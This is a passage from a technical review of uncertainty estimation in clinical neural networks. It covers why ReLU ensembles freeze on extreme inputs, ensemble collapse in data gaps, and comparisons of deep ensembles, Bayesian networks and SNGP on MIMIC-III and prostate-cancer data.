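The networks in question use rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single logit, and let one feature x vary while the patient's other values stay the same. The logit is then

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ)

where j runs over the hidden units and bⱼ absorbs the patient's other features. As x rises, each unit switches on or off at most once, and the graph of f bends at that point. With 30 hidden units, the size of the MIMIC-III networks, there are at most 30 bends. Past the last one, every unit with a positive wⱼ is on and every unit with a negative wⱼ is off. The logit is then a straight line, and its slope is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the units that are on.

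The output of a deeper network can bend more often, but still only a finite number of times. The network's units divide the space of possible patients into finitely many regions, and inside each region the network computes f(x) = Vx + a, where x is now the whole record and V has one row per class and one column per feature. Ulmer and Cinà show that if one feature keeps growing, the patient's record eventually enters a region and stays there. The regions are convex, so the straight path between two points in a region never leaves it. Increasing one feature moves the record in a straight line, so the record cannot leave a region and return. Because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually reach one that extends to infinity.

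Unless the logit f has zero slope in that last region, it rises or falls without limit, and the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) approaches 1 or 0. The derivative of p with respect to x is the slope times p(1 − p). The slope is constant, but p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to about 0.00005 at a logit of 10. Ulmer and Cinà make the same comparison for any number of classes in their Proposition 1.

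### What the theorem requires

Theorem 1 extends the argument to K networks, which may be ensemble members, dropout samples or draws from a distribution over weights. Each network has its own regions, but each one eventually reaches its last region, and beyond the furthest of these points all K predictions are frozen. The theorem has these conditions:

- Every network uses ReLU and ends in a softmax, the generalisation of the logistic function to several classes.
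- Only one feature grows. It is a real number other than zero (multiplication leaves a zero where it is) and has no upper limit.
- In the region where each network ends up, its matrix V contains no zero.
- The uncertainty score is the maximum class probability, the variance across predictions, the predictive entropy or the mutual information.

The condition on V is stronger than necessary for the probabilities to converge. Once every logit is a straight line, they converge whatever the slopes are, and a slope of zero only means that the logit has already stopped changing. Ulmer and Cinà also use the condition to claim that the scores stop responding to the patient's other features, which it does not strictly guarantee. If the logits for death and survival are x + z and x − z, V contains no zero, but the difference between the logits is 2z, so the prediction depends on z however large x becomes.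 Ulmer and Cinà note in a footnote that equal slopes cancel in this way. Exact ties are very unlikely in a trained network, so this exception hardly matters in practice.

### Three members and the signs of their slopes

An invented example shows where an ensemble's output can level off as the input becomes more extreme. Three ensemble members have the logits −1 + 0.8x, −1 + 0.5x and −1 + 0.3x, where x is a standardised feature, so x = 10 is ten standard deviations above the mean. In the lower half of the table, the third slope is −0.3 instead.

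| Third slope | x | Members' predictions | Average | Predictive entropy (bits) | Standard deviation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.45, 0.38, 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.963 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.269 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.45, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.932 | 0.099 | 0.032 |
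| −0.3 | 10 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.919 | 0.459 | 0.828 |
| −0.3 | 100 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.918 | 0.471 | 0.918 |

When all three slopes are positive, disagreement between the members' predicted probabilities rises a little at x = 10 and then vanishes. Their logits still differ widely, at 79, 49 and 29 when x = 100. The spread of the logits is a hundred times larger than at x = 1, but the logistic function maps all three to a probability of almost exactly 1. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover scores that use the raw logits, such as the one Blattmann and colleagues prefer.

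With one negative slope, the average prediction settles at 2/3. Mutual information then works very well as a detector, rising from 0.032 to 0.918 bits. Predictive entropy still fails because it is slightly lower at x = 100 than at x = 1. The ordinary patient's prognosis was already uncertain, so its entropy could not rise much.

The sizes of the slopes affect how soon the prediction levels off, but the limit depends only on their signs. If m of K members have a positive slope and the rest a negative one, the average prediction tends to m/K, and predictive entropy and mutual information both tend to the entropy of that fraction. For an ensemble of five, this entropy limit can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. If a feature were unrelated to the outcome and each member's slope took a random sign, all five would agree only one time in 16. But if high values of the feature clearly predict death in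 the training data, every member will probably learn a positive slope near the edge of the data and continue it outwards. An absurd value is therefore most likely to go unnoticed in the features that matter most to the mortality prediction.

Shared signs would also account for the below-chance detection in the feature-scaling experiment, since they make the uncertainty settle below that of ordinary patients.

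### Exceptions near decision boundaries

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on "half moons", a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, with 500 training points and two features. A single network had large, open-ended areas of constant confidence, as the theorem predicts. It also had strips running outwards from the data in which its uncertainty stayed sensitive to small changes in the input. These strips follow the decision boundaries, where the network gives the two classes equal probability.

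A point that moves along one axis soon gets far from a boundary that runs at an angle to that axis, and its prediction stops changing as usual. If the boundary is parallel to the axis, the point can move alongside it forever without its prediction becoming certain. Ulmer and Cinà treat this as the main way to violate the condition on V. In one of their plots, about 6.3% of the points had a V with at least one zero, and all of these points lay in a single corner region. A zero can also arise when every hidden unit that responds to a feature is inactive, so the logit stays constant as that feature changes.

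With several networks, these uncertain strips can widen or shrink, depending on how much the members differ. MC dropout, scored by mutual information, had a band of low uncertainty that extended well beyond the training points. As in the earlier toy example, the plain ensemble reduced this band and the anchored ensemble almost removed it. This fits the three-member example, because diverse members are more likely to have slopes of opposite sign. Ulmer and Cinà left out Bayes by Backprop because it was again too hard to train.

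In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) later found a similar pattern on different synthetic data. They tested four deep-learning methods, including an ensemble and MC dropout, on three two-class datasets. All four methods gave reasonably accurate probabilities where data were plentiful, but none gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data elsewhere. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the datasets and methods they tested.

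### The earlier proof for a single network

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that when all features in a patient's record are scaled up by the same factor, a single ReLU network's probability for one class tends to 1. This holds for almost any record, provided that no two classes respond identically to every feature in any of the network's linear regions. Hein and colleagues find such a match hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. Their proof covers convolutional, residual and pooling layers, because all of these keep the network piecewise linear. Ulmer and Cinà later derived the same limit for a single growing feature, provided that no two classes have the same slope for that feature.

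Temperature scaling cannot prevent high confidence on extreme inputs. Dividing the logits by 10 turns a logit of 79 into 7.9, but a feature value ten times larger brings it back to about 79. More generally, Hein and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of the output probabilities will identify these inputs, so the network or its training has to change.

Hein and colleagues offer radial basis function (RBF) networks as a contrast. In an RBF network, each logit for a patient record x is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training record xₗ. Each term shrinks as x gets farther from xₗ, so far from all the training records the logits approach zero and the classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues also prove a formula for the distance required. With two classes, γ = 1 and a total difference of 10 between the weights of the two classes, both probabilities are between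 0.49 and 0.51 for any patient more than 2.5 units from the nearest training record. A classifier can therefore be designed to be uncertain far from its training data, although most medical teams do not use RBF networks.

Neither proof applies directly to images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range. Hein and colleagues showed that high-confidence noise images can also occur within that range, and reduced the problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them. Hospital records fit the theorems better, because a faulty interface can store a heart rate of 80,000.

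### Whether Gaussian weights solve the problem

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They prove that, for two classes, giving the weights a Gaussian (normal) distribution instead of single values keeps confidence far from the data below a limit smaller than 1. Doing this for the last layer alone is enough.

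Their argument starts from a standard approximation. If the logit has mean m and variance v across the sampled weights, the averaged probability is roughly 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

When the whole record is multiplied by a growing factor δ, the mean logit m eventually grows in proportion to δ and the variance v in proportion to δ². The square root in the denominator then also grows in proportion to δ, so z levels off. For the last-layer version, the limit of |z| is at most ‖μ‖/√(πλ/8), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction the data determine best.

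If a classifier has a single weight with mean μ and standard deviation s, its average prediction for a huge input is the share of sampled weights that are positive. That share is 84% if μ equals s and 99.87% if μ is three times s.

In both theorems, the prediction therefore levels off at a value set by the members' slopes. With Gaussian weights, the exact average cannot reach 1, because a Gaussian always puts some probability on both sides of zero, but the five members of an ensemble can easily all have slopes of the same sign, which brings their average to 1. In practice the guarantee for Gaussian weights is weaker, because programs often average a finite number of samples. If μ is three times s, there is an 87% chance that 100 samples are all positive, and the computed confidence is then 1.

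Keeping confidence below 1 also does not guarantee that uncertainty will separate OOD from ID patients. A mortality model that gives an ordinary patient a 13% risk of death is 87% confident that the patient will survive. If its confidence far from the data levels off at 95%, the bound holds, but the model is more confident about the abnormal patient than the ordinary one. The bound also weakens as the training set grows, because more data narrow the distribution over the weights.

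Kristiadi and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained network's weights, wide where the training loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. They used two-class versions of four image datasets, with noise images multiplied by 100 as the OOD inputs. Applied to only the last layer, the method detected these inputs with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00, while the ordinary network's AUROCs ranged from 0.002 to about 0.5. This is a large improvement, but the test favoured the method because they had used unscaled noise images to choose the width of the prior.

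With all ten classes of handwritten digits, and noise multiplied by 2,000, the results depended on the version of the approximation:

| Approximation | Average confidence on digits | Average confidence on noise | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.2% | 100.0% | 0.001 |
| Last layer only | 98.4% | 99.9% | 0.096 |
| All layers, weights independent | 84.5% | 84.9% | 0.537 |
| All layers, weights correlated | 92.9% | 55.6% | 0.973 |

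The version with independent weights has bounded confidence but does not detect the noise. Its confidence is far below 100% on both noise and real digits, and its AUROC is close to that of random guessing. These results do not contradict the theorem, which covers only two classes. The digits are an exception among the experiments, since the last-layer version detected the scaled noise almost perfectly on the other three datasets. However, a hospital would not know in advance whether its own data would behave like the digits or like the other datasets.

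### Adding uncertainty that grows faster

The same researchers soon acknowledged that the limit on confidence can be close to 1. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attributed the problem to the finite number of hidden units, which lets the variance of the logit grow only with the square of the distance from the training data. To address this, they added a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many more ReLU units spread over the whole input space. It adds almost no variance near the training data, but far away its variance grows with the cube of the distance.

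If m grows in proportion to δ and v in proportion to δ³, then z shrinks in proportion to 1/√δ. The prediction approaches 50:50, or 1/C for each of C classes, at least under the approximations used in the proof. The uncertainty still converges to a fixed value, as in Ulmer and Cinà's theorem, but that value is now the maximum. Predictive entropy would then give the absurd record a higher uncertainty score than any ordinary patient whose prognosis is not itself 50:50.

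However, the guarantee can take effect only at very extreme inputs. The added variance is an average over all input features, so a single extreme value among 588 contributes little. Suppose the logit is −1 + 0.8x, as in the earlier example, the scale of the Gaussian process is 1, and the network's own weights have no uncertainty. The predicted risk is still 0.995 at x = 100 and falls only to 0.63 at x = 10,000. A larger scale would reduce confidence at less extreme inputs, but teams have to keep it small enough that predictions for ordinary patients don't change.

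Kristiadi and colleagues found that the basic version of their method has little effect close to the data, and extended it to the network's hidden layers, where an abnormal input may lie further from the training examples. The extended version did better on ordinary OOD images. At a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate for a network trained on handwritten digits averaged 3.6% to 3.9% over five OOD datasets, compared with 23.0% for a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the rates were 24.2% to 29.6% for the extended version, 38.9% for a single network and 51.0% for the ensemble.

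### Patients and networks outside the proof

The argument does not apply to categorical features such as diagnosis codes, which are present or absent and cannot become arbitrarily large. Ulmer and Cinà note that a proof for such features cannot rely on limits, so it would have to deal directly with the difference between the training data and the new distribution. The theorem does not cover an unfamiliar diagnosis, which may be the most important abnormality in a record.

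Predictions probably also freeze in networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, because GELU behaves like ReLU at both extremes, but Ulmer and Cinà left this open. The older tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so the hidden units in a tanh network saturate first and the logit settles at a finite value. The prediction still freezes but need not approach certainty.

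The type of normalisation also affects whether the theorem applies. At prediction time, batch normalisation only scales and shifts each unit by fixed constants, so the network stays piecewise linear and the theorem still holds. Layer normalisation divides a patient's hidden values by their standard deviation. When one feature dominates, this division cancels out its size, and the logits again settle at finite values. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, so neither of the proofs for ReLU networks applies to them directly, but this reasoning gives no grounds to expect high uncertainty for abnormal patients.

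There is also evidence that networks are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the plain confidence of a single network scores between 75% and 99% at detecting OOD images, depending on the datasets and network type. It also confirms that, in low dimensions, networks are highly confident on points far from the data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) proposes that as inputs move away from the training distribution, predictions often drift towards the best constant guess, the one a network would make without any input.

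These findings are compatible with the proofs, because the proofs concern inputs multiplied by a large number, and unfamiliar photographs do not differ from familiar ones in that way. They are only mildly reassuring for intensive care, though, because the best constant guess for a mortality model is the overall death rate, about 13% in MIMIC-III. An abnormal patient with that prediction would rank as less uncertain than every ordinary patient whose predicted risk lies between 13% and 87%.

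The saturation argument's most important omission is that it does not cover patients whose values all fall within the normal range. Theorem 1 describes a limit and does not give the distance at which the freezing begins. In the three-member example, the members still disagreed slightly more at ten standard deviations than at one. An emergency patient with unremarkable readings in an unfamiliar combination is far from that limit. The argument explains the corrupted heart rates well, but it cannot explain why the same ensembles missed whole groups of real patients. Those patients fell in gaps inside the range of the data, where the geometry does not prevent the members from disagreeing.

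## Ensembles whose disagreement does not track missing evidence

In three studies from 2024 and 2025, a group at Leipzig University used intensive-care and prostate-cancer records to test whether ensemble members disagree more where training data are scarce. The group concluded that disagreement mostly follows the predicted risk and indicates little about how much data support a prediction. There is strong evidence that disagreement follows predicted risk, but weaker evidence that it carries no information about missing data, and one of the group's experiments counts against that second claim.

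### Discarding the most uncertain half of the patients

Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a MIMIC-III stay. They used transformers, networks that read a record as a sequence of entries and learn which entries to relate to each other. They tested a single transformer with two variational Bayesian layers before its output, and an ensemble of the 33 best transformers from a search over several sizes, whose members differed in architecture and random starting weights. The ensemble had a mortality AUROC of 0.868 and the Bayesian model 0.862, close to the 0.870 of the best published model on the same benchmark. Both were well calibrated, so the underfitting that weakened Bayes by Backprop in the 2020 comparison was not a problem here.

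The researchers judged the uncertainty scores with a rejection test. They ranked the patients by uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain half and recalculated the mortality AUROC on the rest. If high uncertainty marks predictions that rest on little evidence, those predictions should be worse than average, and the AUROC should rise without them. With mutual information as the score, the AUROC rose by 0.056 for the ensemble and 0.037 for the Bayesian transformer.

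Two other scores make this result look less impressive. Predictive entropy, which does not measure disagreement, gave larger gains of 0.075 and 0.073. Logit spread, a measure of disagreement, lowered the AUROC by 0.056 and 0.092. It is odd that mutual information helps while logit spread does harm, since both measure disagreement among the same networks. Both results make sense if the scores mainly sort patients by predicted risk.

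Rejecting patients based on their predicted risk alone can raise the AUROC. Suppose a model at an invented hospital with 1,000 patients gives 450 patients a risk of death of 2%, 500 patients a risk of 14% and 50 patients a risk of 96%. Every probability is exactly right, so there is no epistemic uncertainty. If 9, 70 and 48 patients die in the three groups, the AUROC is 0.81. The 500 patients at 14% have the highest predictive entropy. Removing them raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the remaining patients are nearly all clear cases. Predictive entropy therefore does well on the rejection test by removing ambiguous patients, even though there is no epistemic uncertainty to detect.

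Mutual information does much the same thing. For small differences between members, it is roughly

p(1 − p) · v / (2 ln 2) bits

where p is the average predicted risk and v is the variance of the members' logits. If two members' logits differ by 1, the mutual information is 0.044 bits when their average logit corresponds to a risk of 50%, but only 0.0035 bits when it corresponds to 2%. The same disagreement counts for twelve times less in a low-risk patient. Lindenmeyer and colleagues found that the members of their ensemble did not diverge nearly enough at the extremes to make up for this.

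They describe the uncertainty as highest near the class prior, the overall share of patients who die (about 13%). Entropy and mutual information in fact peak near 50%. But a well-calibrated model gives most patients a risk below 13%, and for them a prediction closer to the prior is also closer to 50%. Both descriptions therefore rank most patients in the same order by uncertainty.

This matters beyond one study because the rejection test is popular, as the review by Kurz and colleagues found. *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk of infection* (2020) used a related comparison for a model that combines 28 learners to predict outcomes in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. The hazard ratio between predicted risk groups was 7.3 for the 261 patients on whom the learners agreed strongly, and 2.1 for the 385 on whom they agreed less. Agreement is therefore useful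 for picking out reliable predictions, but these results don't establish that it measures evidence, since learners also tend to agree most on clear cases.

The distinction may not matter much for failure detection. A clinician can use entropy to set aside doubtful predictions, and on the MIMIC-III patients entropy worked better for this than mutual information. However, a single network can also provide an entropy score, so this result does not justify training 33 networks.

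### Comparing only patients with similar predicted risk

Lindenmeyer and colleagues then removed the effect of predicted risk. They grouped the predictions into bins of similar risk and replaced each patient's uncertainty with its rank within the bin, with ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. Discarding the most uncertain half of patients then removes half of every bin, so the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients stays the same. The table gives the change in AUROC after discarding half of the patients, with and without this control.

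| Score | Ensemble | Ensemble, with control | Bayesian transformer | Bayesian transformer, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.014 | +0.037 | +0.002 |
| Spread of the logits | −0.056 | +0.006 | −0.092 | −0.003 |

Most of the benefit and most of the harm disappear. For comparison, the ensemble's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.011 over eight test runs. The researchers conclude that once disagreement is separated from predicted risk, using it to discard patients is more or less the same as discarding them at random.

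The control shows convincingly that the original gains came mainly from predicted risk, but the second conclusion is too strong. AUROC depends only on the predicted risks and on who died. Suppose that 200 patients have a predicted risk of 10%. Half of them resemble many patients in the training data, and their true risk is 10%. The other half are poorly covered by the training data, and their true risk is 2% for 50 patients and 18% for the other 50. About ten patients die in each half. If the ensemble members disagree only about the poorly covered patients, disagreement identifies exactly the patients for whom evidence is missing. Yet discarding those patients leaves a death rate of 10% in the bin, and if the other bins behave in the same way, the AUROC does not change.

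Even an ideal Bayesian model could therefore score near zero on this test, because its average prediction already accounts for its uncertainty. The AUROC rises only if predictions with high disagreement are also wrong in a consistent direction, for example too low in the low-risk bins and too high in the high-risk ones. This pattern indicates overconfidence and would be worth detecting. But a result near zero may mean either that disagreement carries no information or that averaging has already corrected for it.

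The study also contains no labelled OOD patients. Its abstract concludes that these methods cannot "reliably recognize OoD samples", but every patient in the experiment comes from the same benchmark as the training data. The inference is partly reasonable, because a model that cannot distinguish sparse from plentiful evidence within one hospital has no obvious way to do so for patients from another. But a random split of one hospital's records puts few test patients in real gaps in the training data, so there may have been little epistemic uncertainty to find. Patients far from the training data might still cause disagreement that ordinary patients do not. Taken alone, the 2024 experiment is good evidence against the rejection test but only suggestive evidence against ensembles as OOD detectors.

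### How ensemble members come to agree across a gap

The paper also gives a reason to expect failure, which it calls a collapse of the posterior distribution. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces joined at bends. For the ensemble members to disagree in a region without training data, each would have to keep some bends there, which Lindenmeyer and colleagues describe as a need to "reserve some capacity" for such regions. Ordinary training does not encourage this, because bends there do nothing to reduce the training loss.

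Common training choices may also reduce disagreement between ensemble members. The optimiser Adam takes larger steps for weights with small or infrequent gradients, so weights that would otherwise have stayed near their random starting values also move to fit the data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, further favours simple functions. Once the random differences have gone, each network connects the two edges of a gap in the data in the simplest way available. The data fix both edges, so all the members make nearly the same predictions in between. Beyond the outermost data only one edge is fixed, so small differences in slope can grow with distance, although saturation at extreme values may then hide them from any score based on probabilities.

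The toy example has one input and one output. The training points form tight clusters at whole numbers on the x-axis, and the output alternates between 1 and −1 from one cluster to the next, so a network trained on them learns a zigzag. When the researchers removed randomly chosen clusters during training, the network lost the bends it had already learned and fitted straight lines between the remaining clusters. For example, if the cluster at x = 1 is removed, where the output was −1, the network predicts 1 there because the neighbouring clusters at 0 and 2 both have an output of 1. An ensemble of such networks would agree almost perfectly in the middle of the gap and be wrong by 2.

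This example is useful because the network started with the right answer in the gap. Diversity that exists early in training can vanish later, even when no data point contradicts it. But the example has only one dimension, and the abstract calls the argument a "heuristic proof". In a patient record with hundreds of values, two networks have many more ways of connecting the same training patients, and the toy example cannot show how many of them the networks would use.

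Collapse would explain why ensembles missed some patient groups in the 2020 experiments. It also suggests that adding members would help little, since each new network tends towards the same simple function. Forcing the members' weights apart may not help either. As Blattmann and colleagues point out, many different weight settings produce nearly identical functions, and earlier research found that ensembles can still collapse when their members are made to repel each other in weight space.

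### Three prostate-cancer models with the same accuracy

In 2025 the Leipzig group compared an ensemble and a variational BNN with SNGP, using data from the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial, a large American study. Blattmann and colleagues selected 7,664 men diagnosed with prostate cancer during the trial. The models predicted death from prostate cancer within 13 years of diagnosis from 34 features, such as tumour stage, blood results, treatment and smoking history. Of these men, 536 (7.0%) died of the disease within that period. Another 2,474 died of other causes and count as negative cases.

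The ensemble had 500 members, so a shortage of networks cannot explain its results. The three models performed almost equally on the measures that medical teams usually report. In six-fold cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.857 for the ensemble and 0.863 for both the BNN and SNGP. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.011 for all three.

Blattmann and colleagues used the variance of the logit as their epistemic score. They calculated it across members for the ensemble and from a formula for SNGP. They then ranked the patients by this score and measured the prediction error in successive subsets, each containing a third of the patients. The error was the negative log-likelihood, −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For SNGP, the error was larger among patients with high epistemic uncertainty, as one would hope. For the ensemble and the BNN, it was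 smaller among patients with high epistemic uncertainty.

The reason is again predicted risk. Both methods gave their highest epistemic uncertainty to patients with a predicted risk near 0 or 1. Blattmann and colleagues trace this to the shape of the training loss, whose curvature with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). At a risk of 50% the curvature is 0.25, and a member that strays from the best logit pays for it. At 2% the curvature is 0.02, so members can drift apart at almost no cost. Under a standard approximation, the variance of the logit is then proportional to

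1 / (p(1 − p))

which is about 13 times larger at 2% than at 50%. This is the mirror image of the bias in mutual information, and it accounts for the AUROC losses that logit spread caused in the 2024 rejection test. Moving from probabilities to logits, which looked like a way to recover hidden disagreement, exchanges one dependence on predicted risk for the opposite one.

Blattmann and colleagues call this extra variance artificial, which is only partly fair. If 50 of 100 similar patients die, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.20. If two of 100 die, it is 0.71. A correct Bayesian calculation would also give a wider posterior for the log-odds in the low-risk group. It is still a mistake to read this spread as a sign that the patient is unfamiliar.

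The favourable result for SNGP needs the same scrutiny. When SNGP has little evidence, it pulls the prediction towards the base rate, here 7%. A well-calibrated prediction of 7% has an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for a prediction of 1%. Patients near the base rate would therefore show larger errors than the many low-risk patients even if SNGP's uncertainty reflected only how close a prediction was to the base rate. The within-risk control from 2024 would have at least partly addressed this. Instead, Blattmann and colleagues plotted uncertainty against predicted risk, saw no build-up at the extremes for SNGP, and then used artificial data in which they knew where evidence was missing.

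### How SNGP measures distance

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and Padhy, 2020) introduced SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. SNGP is a single network that changes an ordinary classifier in two ways. One change keeps the network's representations of dissimilar patients apart, and the other calculates uncertainty from a patient's distance to the training patients.

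An ordinary classifier can map two very different patients to the same internal representation if they have the same risk, and no output layer can then identify which one was unusual. SNGP limits how much each hidden layer can shrink the distance between patients. Each layer adds a correction g(h) to its input h, and spectral normalisation rescales the layer's weights during training so that g changes by at most a fraction c of any change in h. If two patients' representations are a distance d apart before the layer, they are between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart after it. With c = 0.9, a layer can shrink the distance to a tenth of its original value but cannot make the two representations identical.

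The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. A small example shows how its variance behaves. Suppose there is one training patient, the similarity between two patients at distance d is e^(−d²/2), and the noise variance is 0.1. The variance of the prediction is then

v(d) = 1 − e^(−d²) / 1.1

This gives 0.09 for a patient identical to the training patient, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. The formula does not include whether the training patient lived or died, whereas an ensemble's disagreement depends on outcomes because they determine what each member learns.

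A full Gaussian process would run into the same computational limits as Ulmer and colleagues did. SNGP therefore uses a fixed number of random cosine functions (4,096 in the prostate-cancer study) instead of a comparison with every training patient. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of the method, states that the aim is a simple baseline whose variance grows with distance in the hidden representation, not a more accurate Bayesian posterior.

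### Artificial data with a known shortage of evidence

Blattmann and colleagues built a dataset with two features. The probability of the positive class rises steadily along the first feature, and the number of training points varies along the second. Noise in the outcome and scarcity of data are therefore independent, which is seldom true in patient data. The researchers trained all three methods on this uneven sample and tested them on points spread uniformly over the same area.

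SNGP's epistemic uncertainty closely followed the density of the data and was almost unrelated to noise in the outcome. The uncertainty of the ensemble and the BNN depended only weakly on density and strongly on the predicted probability, peaking when that probability was near 0 or 1. The pattern was the same as in the prostate-cancer patients but more pronounced, so a quirk of the trial data cannot fully explain it.

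This is the best evidence for the group's claim because it does not use prediction error as a stand-in for missing evidence. However, the standard of comparison favours SNGP. Blattmann and colleagues define the ideal predictor as one that returns to 50:50 wherever data are scarce, which is how a Gaussian process with a local similarity function behaves. In their dataset, the class probability does not depend on the second feature, so a network would be right to continue the pattern from the dense end to the sparse end and wrong to return to 50:50. Low ensemble disagreement in the sparse region amounts to assuming that the pattern continues.

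That assumption is often sensible in medicine, which is one reason mortality models transferred so well between MIMIC-III and eICU. But the few records in the sparse region do not establish it, and a warning system should not depend on the pattern continuing. Distance is safer for OOD detection, although it will produce some warnings about patients for whom the model would have predicted well.

Blattmann and colleagues propose showing clinicians each patient's predicted risk and epistemic uncertainty. A patient with a predicted risk near the base rate and low uncertainty resembles many earlier patients, so further review would add little. If the same predicted risk comes with high uncertainty, the prediction deserves little weight, and clinicians should rely on their own judgement or collect more data. An ensemble whose uncertainty rises mainly at the extremes of predicted risk cannot distinguish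 these two cases. Blattmann and colleagues describe their findings as evidence, not a definitive ranking, because they tested one real task and a limited set of architectures.

### Hospital records altered on purpose

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, *Journal of Personalized Medicine*, 2025) reported the missing test with labelled OOD patients. It again used MIMIC-III mortality prediction, with an ensemble of eight transformers (AUROC 0.858) and an average of four SNGP transformers (AUROC 0.855).

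The researchers made abnormal patients by altering anywhere from a few to all of the entries in real patients' records. In some records they replaced entries with random numbers. In others they used values from other patients, so that each value was realistic and only the combination was not. The alarm threshold was the 70th percentile of uncertainty among unaltered test patients, so 30% of those patients set off the alarm. A score unrelated to the alterations would miss 70% of the altered patients.

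| Method | Missed, random entries | Missed, swapped entries |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.62% | 33.7% |
| SNGP | under 0.7% | 22.3% |

SNGP did better on both kinds of alteration. For swapped entries, the gap is wider than the variation between the ensemble's runs, and even the best run missed 29.6%. The ensemble also missed a few patients whose records were at least half random numbers. Even rare misses of this kind are worrying, because an interface fault that scrambled half a record would be serious on a ward.

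The same table shows that the ensemble's disagreement was useful, flagging about 66% of the patients with swapped entries compared with 30% of ordinary patients. Some of the patients it missed had only a few altered values. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 conclusion that disagreement selects patients at random. The results are consistent if disagreement is a weak signal within the hospital's ordinary population and a moderate one for records that no real patient would produce. Either method would still be uncomfortable to use because of its false alarms. Among 1,000 ordinary patients and ten altered ones, each would raise 300 false alarms, while the ensemble would catch about seven of the ten and SNGP about eight.

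The contrast was much sharper on two simple two-dimensional datasets, the interlocking half moons and a set of vertical stripes with gaps between them. The ensemble, here with 27 members, had low uncertainty between the moons and detected almost none of the test points between the stripes, as the collapse argument predicts. SNGP detected every OOD point in both datasets.

SNGP may have lost this advantage on hospital records for several reasons. The group left the transformer's attention layers unmodified because it had no established way to make them preserve distance. The network also averages the representations of all entries before making its prediction, which discards information about how patients differ. This may make swapped records especially hard to detect, because a patient assembled from the values of many others has an average close to that of the whole population. MIMIC-III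 is also repetitive, so swapping one patient's normal heart rate for another's changes very little, and arguably a detector should not react to it.

The altered patients are synthetic, and according to the paper, some may combine attributes that exclude each other. Such combinations are more like data-entry errors than like a new disease. The comparison also used a fairly simple ensemble, without anchors or any other method to keep its members different from one another.

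All three studies have the same five authors. Blattmann and colleagues cite a fourth comparison from the group, on the risk of delirium, which also favoured SNGP over an ensemble. Shared data processing, code and tuning habits could produce a consistent advantage that others would not find, so replication elsewhere matters more than usual. Liu and colleagues reported more modest results when they introduced SNGP. On image and language tasks, it was competitive with deep ensembles at OOD detection and better than other single-network methods, but they did not claim that it was better than ensembles. The broader idea of stating the prior explicitly has some independent support. In *Informative Priors Improve the Reliability of Multimodal Clinical Data Classification*, Lechuga Lopez, Rudner and Shamout (2023) designed a prior for stochastic networks from the clinical data themselves, after finding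 that the usual ad hoc methods do not improve reliability consistently.

### Two hundred networks that disagree about individual patients

An older, much-cited study seems to contradict the idea of collapse. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 recurrent networks on MIMIC-III that differed only in their random seed. The networks predicted mortality almost equally well, with an average test AUROC of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003, but their predictions for some patients differed widely. The largest gap between the lowest and highest predicted risk for a single patient was 57.5 percentage points.

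This disagreement also affected decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's alarm threshold so that it would catch 70% of deaths. Nearly all the networks then agreed on some patients, but for others the decision depended heavily on the random seed. This variation can't be seen in the average prediction or in any single network, which is a good reason to look at an ensemble's spread even if it is a poor detector of OOD patients.

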